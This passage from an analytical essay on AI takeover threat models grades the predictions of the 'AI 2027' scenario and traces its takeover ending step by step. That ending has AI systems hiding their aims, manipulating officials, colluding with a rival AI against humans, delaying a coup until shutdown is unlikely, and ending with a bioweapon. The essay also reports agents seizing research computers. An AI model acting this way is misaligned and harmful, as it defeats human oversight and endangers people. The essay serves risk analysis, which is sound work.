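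They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Outsiders also can't check much of METR's estimate because of Anthropic's redactions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a round-up of reactions, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks a takeover is possible within six to twelve months, but that many others are sceptical.

The scenario's near-term predictions are a better test than its authors' changing medians. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace, below the August estimate of 70% to 90%. The table lists some individual results from the two gradings.

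| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| 85% on a standard test of software engineering by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | 0 to 2 months |
| AI begins to automate coding in early 2026 | Largely correct |
| China starts merging its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
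| The leading company can keep out major criminal hackers and disgruntled staff by mid-2026 | Probably not, since OpenAI and Anthropic are not yet secure against AI agents |

The authors graded their own scenario, but forecasters at FutureSearch, who had thought it too fast and far-fetched, reached a similar view a year later. They found many of its specific predictions "scarily close to our reality".

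The worst predictions were about how people respond to AI. Besides the predictions about China and security, the authors consider their prediction about public attention their biggest error, because the survey they chose showed no increase. These errors matter because the later steps of the takeover depend mostly on what governments and the public do. The authors are also less confident in those steps. Their forecasts up to 2026 mostly extended existing trends, but they compare predicting the plans of superhuman AI systems to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

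### From a committee vote to a bioweapon

By September 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain relies on the AI system Agent-4 for most of its research and for its own cybersecurity. Safety staff find signs, but no proof, that Agent-4 is working against them, and someone leaks their memo to the press. The government then sets up a committee with the company to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The table follows the ending of *AI 2027* in which AI takes over.

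| Step | What the AI systems gain | Later step that uses it | Does it need a human decision they don't control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee keeps Agent-4 running, October 2027 | Time to design a successor loyal to Agent-4 | All of them | Yes, a vote of six to four |
| Committee trusts the successor, Agent-5, November 2027 | More freedom to act in business, lobbying and defence research | Advising officials | Yes; the President also turns down a treaty with China |
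| Officials rely on Agent-5's advice, from December 2027 | Inside knowledge, favours and protection from shutdown | Public release and military use | Partly; officials could still switch it off |
| Agent-5 runs much of the economy, 2028 | Money and public goodwill | Special economic zones | Partly; regulators and investors must agree |
| Agent-5 makes a secret deal with China's leading AI, 2028 | An ally in place of its only serious opponent | Arms build-up and treaty | No, but the Chinese system must be willing |
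| Robots and weapons pour out of the zones, 2028 | Factories and armed force | Independence from human workers | Yes; both governments waive rules and take humans out of the loop |
| One AI system replaces both, 2029 | No remaining rival | Worldwide expansion | In form only, since both sides follow AI advice |
| Robots spread into human areas, then a bioweapon, 2030 | Permanent control | None | No |

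Early gains that make later steps easier don't explain how the takeover in "AI 2027" gets past its first step. The company's oversight committee votes to keep using Agent-4, but two changed votes would have reversed the decision and led to the scenario's other ending. Agent-4's position inside the company gives the majority a reason not to stop it, but they also fear a Chinese competitor two months behind. That competitor is so close largely because Chinese spies stole an earlier model, a theft Agent-4 had no part in.

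After the vote, each gain helps with the next. Agent-5 can read the company's messages, so it knows what evidence would reassure the committee. The committee gives it more freedom, which leads to work for officials. What those officials tell it makes its advice and lobbying more effective. Agent-5 doesn't need superhuman persuasion for this. According to AI 2027, the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

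It is hard to believe that a typical lobbyist's persuasive skill would be enough for every step of the takeover in AI 2027. Such a lobbyist can win a contract but would have trouble persuading two rival governments to let the same kind of system run their armies. The story is more plausible if officials also get something they badly want, such as a growing economy or protection against an enemy, and Agent-5, the AI in the scenario, provides both.

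Trust also grows because nothing goes wrong. Each month without a disaster makes the people who warned of one look more foolish, and by 2028 others are joking about them. Most conspiracies are more likely to be exposed as time passes, but in this one the evidence becomes less persuasive to the people who could act on it.

Agent-5 considers an open coup in December 2027 but decides against it because humans could probably still shut it down. Suppose, with invented figures, that a coup then would succeed 60% of the time and an attack two years later 99% of the time. Waiting is better unless humans have more than about a 39% chance of stopping the system in the meantime. An AI that expects its odds to improve therefore has a reason to behave well for years. If it expected to be caught soon, it might attack earlier, despite the higher chance of failure.

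The secret deal with the Chinese system is another weak point. That system understands what Agent-5 is doing and could expose it, which might unite the two governments against both systems. Instead, the two systems agree to support each other against the humans. "AI 2027" supposes that AI systems that know how to build a successor with chosen goals could settle their differences by building one that serves both. Earlier gains make Agent-5 a more attractive partner, but the deal also requires that two separately trained systems both be misaligned and that neither prefer to side with humans against the other.

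Once the two AIs have agreed, each helps the other win over its own government. Agent-5 tells American officers that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about America. Each country then builds up its weapons, which makes the warnings given to the other country true.

### Factories that build factories

The AI systems need human workers to keep operating until robots can run the power stations, mines and chip factories. In the scenario, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans production and ordinary rules don't apply. Workers follow the AI's instructions through phones and glasses, and most of the new capacity is used to build more.

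Factories already produce machines for other factories, but their growth also depends on people. A country that doubles its machines without doubling its workers soon has idle machines. If robots do the work, factories can also produce the workers that new factories need.

Suppose machines worth $100 million produce $100 million of goods a year after paying for materials and energy. If all of those goods go into new machines and a tenth of the old ones wear out, the stock grows by 90% in a year and doubles in about 13 months. If half the output goes to consumers and weapons instead, the stock doubles in about two years. Growth is exponential even though returns are constant, as with savings at a fixed interest rate.

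*The Industrial Explosion*, which Forethought published in 2025, divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. The paper estimates that individual workers could produce twice as much, that better-run organisations could triple output, and that twice as many people might do manual work. Together these would raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Output would double every year or so during that time, but the gain would happen only once, because organisations can't keep tripling their output through better management.

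In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that such a system could copy itself in about a year, even with current physical technology. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also got a doubling time of about a year for a fully automated economy, using standard data on what each American industry buys from the others. These data show how much of the economy's output it would take to reproduce the whole. *AI 2027* offers a cruder check by noting that a car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. The third stage relies on machines built at a very small scale, which might copy themselves much faster.

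Today's robot industry grows much more slowly, with output across all types of robot doubling about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*. The limited supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move slowly and accurately, currently caps possible humanoid production at about 500,000 a year, or 30 times what companies now make. In the scenario, the zones make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. If these were all humanoids, humanoid output would have to double between nine and ten times from today's level. That would take about 28 years if output doubled every three years, and more than nine if it doubled every year.

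The comparison is somewhat unfair, because many of the scenario's robots would be simpler machines. AI 2027 also predicts that governments will convert existing factories, as they did in the Second World War, and superhuman designers might avoid scarce parts. But in the first year, most of the increase would have to come from converted factories, because robots would not yet have built many of their own.

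Construction time limits growth even when money and designs are plentiful. Suppose an industry would double every year if new factories started work at once. If each factory takes a year to build, the industry doubles about every 19 months, and if each takes two years, it doubles every two years. Lighter and less durable buildings would help. Forethought's interview with Binder, *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, makes the point that cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy.

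Binder doesn't regard scarce raw materials as a hard barrier, but they could still cause delays. An industry that uses a thousandth of the world's copper would need all of it after ten doublings, and opening a new mine today often takes more than a decade. Energy poses a similar problem, since every new factory needs power before it can produce the equipment for the next power station. AI could speed up the digging and building, but many of the delays come from permits and local opposition. In the scenario, special zones remove those delays, but governments have to create the zones.

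### Could one country outgrow the rest?

If the two AI systems had not made a deal, one of them might have won by growing faster. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. The country would not have to conquer anyone first, although a large enough industrial lead would make conquest easier.

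Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output, and its output begins to double every year while everyone else's doubles every 20 years. After two years it produces 55% of the total, and after five years 90%. But if the others adopt the same technology after two years, its share stays at 55%. The head start gives the country a much larger share, which it keeps but doesn't increase once everyone's output doubles at the same steady rate.

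The leader's share will keep rising only if its growth accelerates as its economy gets larger, or if it stops others from copying. Growth can accelerate if more production also brings better robots. Similarly, in AI research, a fixed lead in time becomes a growing advantage only if progress speeds up.

The leader would also need minerals, land and components that it doesn't have. Other countries could refuse to trade, or demand robots in exchange, which would help them catch up. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage at this stage, and could win the industrial race after losing the race to build advanced AI. If so, an AI system with the strongest software might still need partners in another country.

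### Reliance that builds on itself

In the scenario, people come to depend on an AI system that is plotting against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control of their institutions without such a plot, even if no AI system wanted power and each one did roughly what its users asked.

Economies, cultures and states have usually served people partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, institutions will need people less, which weakens one of the main reasons they respond to what people want.

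Each of these changes can speed up the others. Companies that replace workers with AI earn more and can spend some of it on lobbying for looser rules. A state that collects more of its revenue from those companies has a stronger reason to loosen them. As AI systems write more of what people read and more people turn to them for company, relying on AI comes to seem normal, and voters object less when governments rely on it. A politician who wanted to undo these changes would face richer companies, a poorer workforce and a public that liked the products.

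As an example of how the economy affects the state, suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's wages and spending. A general strike would quickly cripple the government. If taxes on AI companies came to provide 80% instead, the same strike would threaten only a fifth of its revenue. Citizens could still vote, but one of the threats that made governments respect their votes would be much weaker.

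States that depend on oil revenue are a rough precedent. Many of their governments need little from taxpayers and largely ignore them, but Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and has kept them. This suggests that the outcome depends on what people set up before the money arrives. Citizens who owned shares in AI companies, or whose governments taxed those companies heavily early on, might keep much of their influence.

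Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, because a company that keeps human managers may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that limits AI may fall behind its neighbours. Laws and treaties can change those incentives, but the governments that would have to adopt them are under the same competitive pressure.

At first, people would choose each step and often benefit from it, so this process might not be a takeover. It would become one if they later wanted control back and could not get it. Defenders would then have no hidden group to remove and no stolen access to cancel. They would also have little to uncover, because tax records and employment figures would show the growing dependence.

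### Slow adoption

Both stories assume that people hand over important work quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people probably won't. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, and the slow process of changing how organisations work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work.

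"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are most serious. One of its examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Failures like this make institutions careful, and regulation makes them more so.

They also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Humans owe most of their power to tools and institutions, not to better brains than their ancestors had. An AI system might therefore be very intelligent but have little power, provided people limit what it can control. They think much of the debate about takeover assumes that intelligence leads easily to power.

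Scott Alexander answers part of this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He agrees that factory construction and regulation can slow automation of the economy. If AI progress also had to wait for the economy, the whole process might take decades. In the scenario, AI avoids that wait by improving its own software first, so it is far more capable when it takes on the slower physical work.

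Events in 2026 have so far followed his order. Binder writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, although Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect slower growth. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors notes that AI company revenue is further ahead of the scenario's predictions than it was at the first grading.

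Revenue is only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, because a customer can pay for a lot of AI without letting it make important decisions. Their account looks better outside software, as the pace of robot production shows. Governments have also been less compliant than the one in the scenario. According to Binder, the United States temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release because of its hacking abilities.

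The break-in at Hugging Face counts partly against them. The agents gained control of research computers that nobody had decided to give them, so careful adoption elsewhere would not have prevented it. But OpenAI's staff could stop the runs within hours of the alarm, because the company owned the machines and people ran them.

Slow adoption is also a weaker limit on steps that involve few people. The committee in *AI 2027* has ten votes, and a few hundred politicians, officials and officers would be enough for the next step. An AI system could win their trust long before most hospitals or factories had changed how they worked. Slow adoption would limit the robot factories more, because they need land, investors, permits and very large numbers of workers.

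If the industrial stage took ten years instead of two, the AI systems would have to hide their aims for much longer from people who could still switch them off. As with Cotra's hidden group, the extra time would help humans less if the systems became harder to expose, or if officials who relied on them became less willing to act on what they learned.
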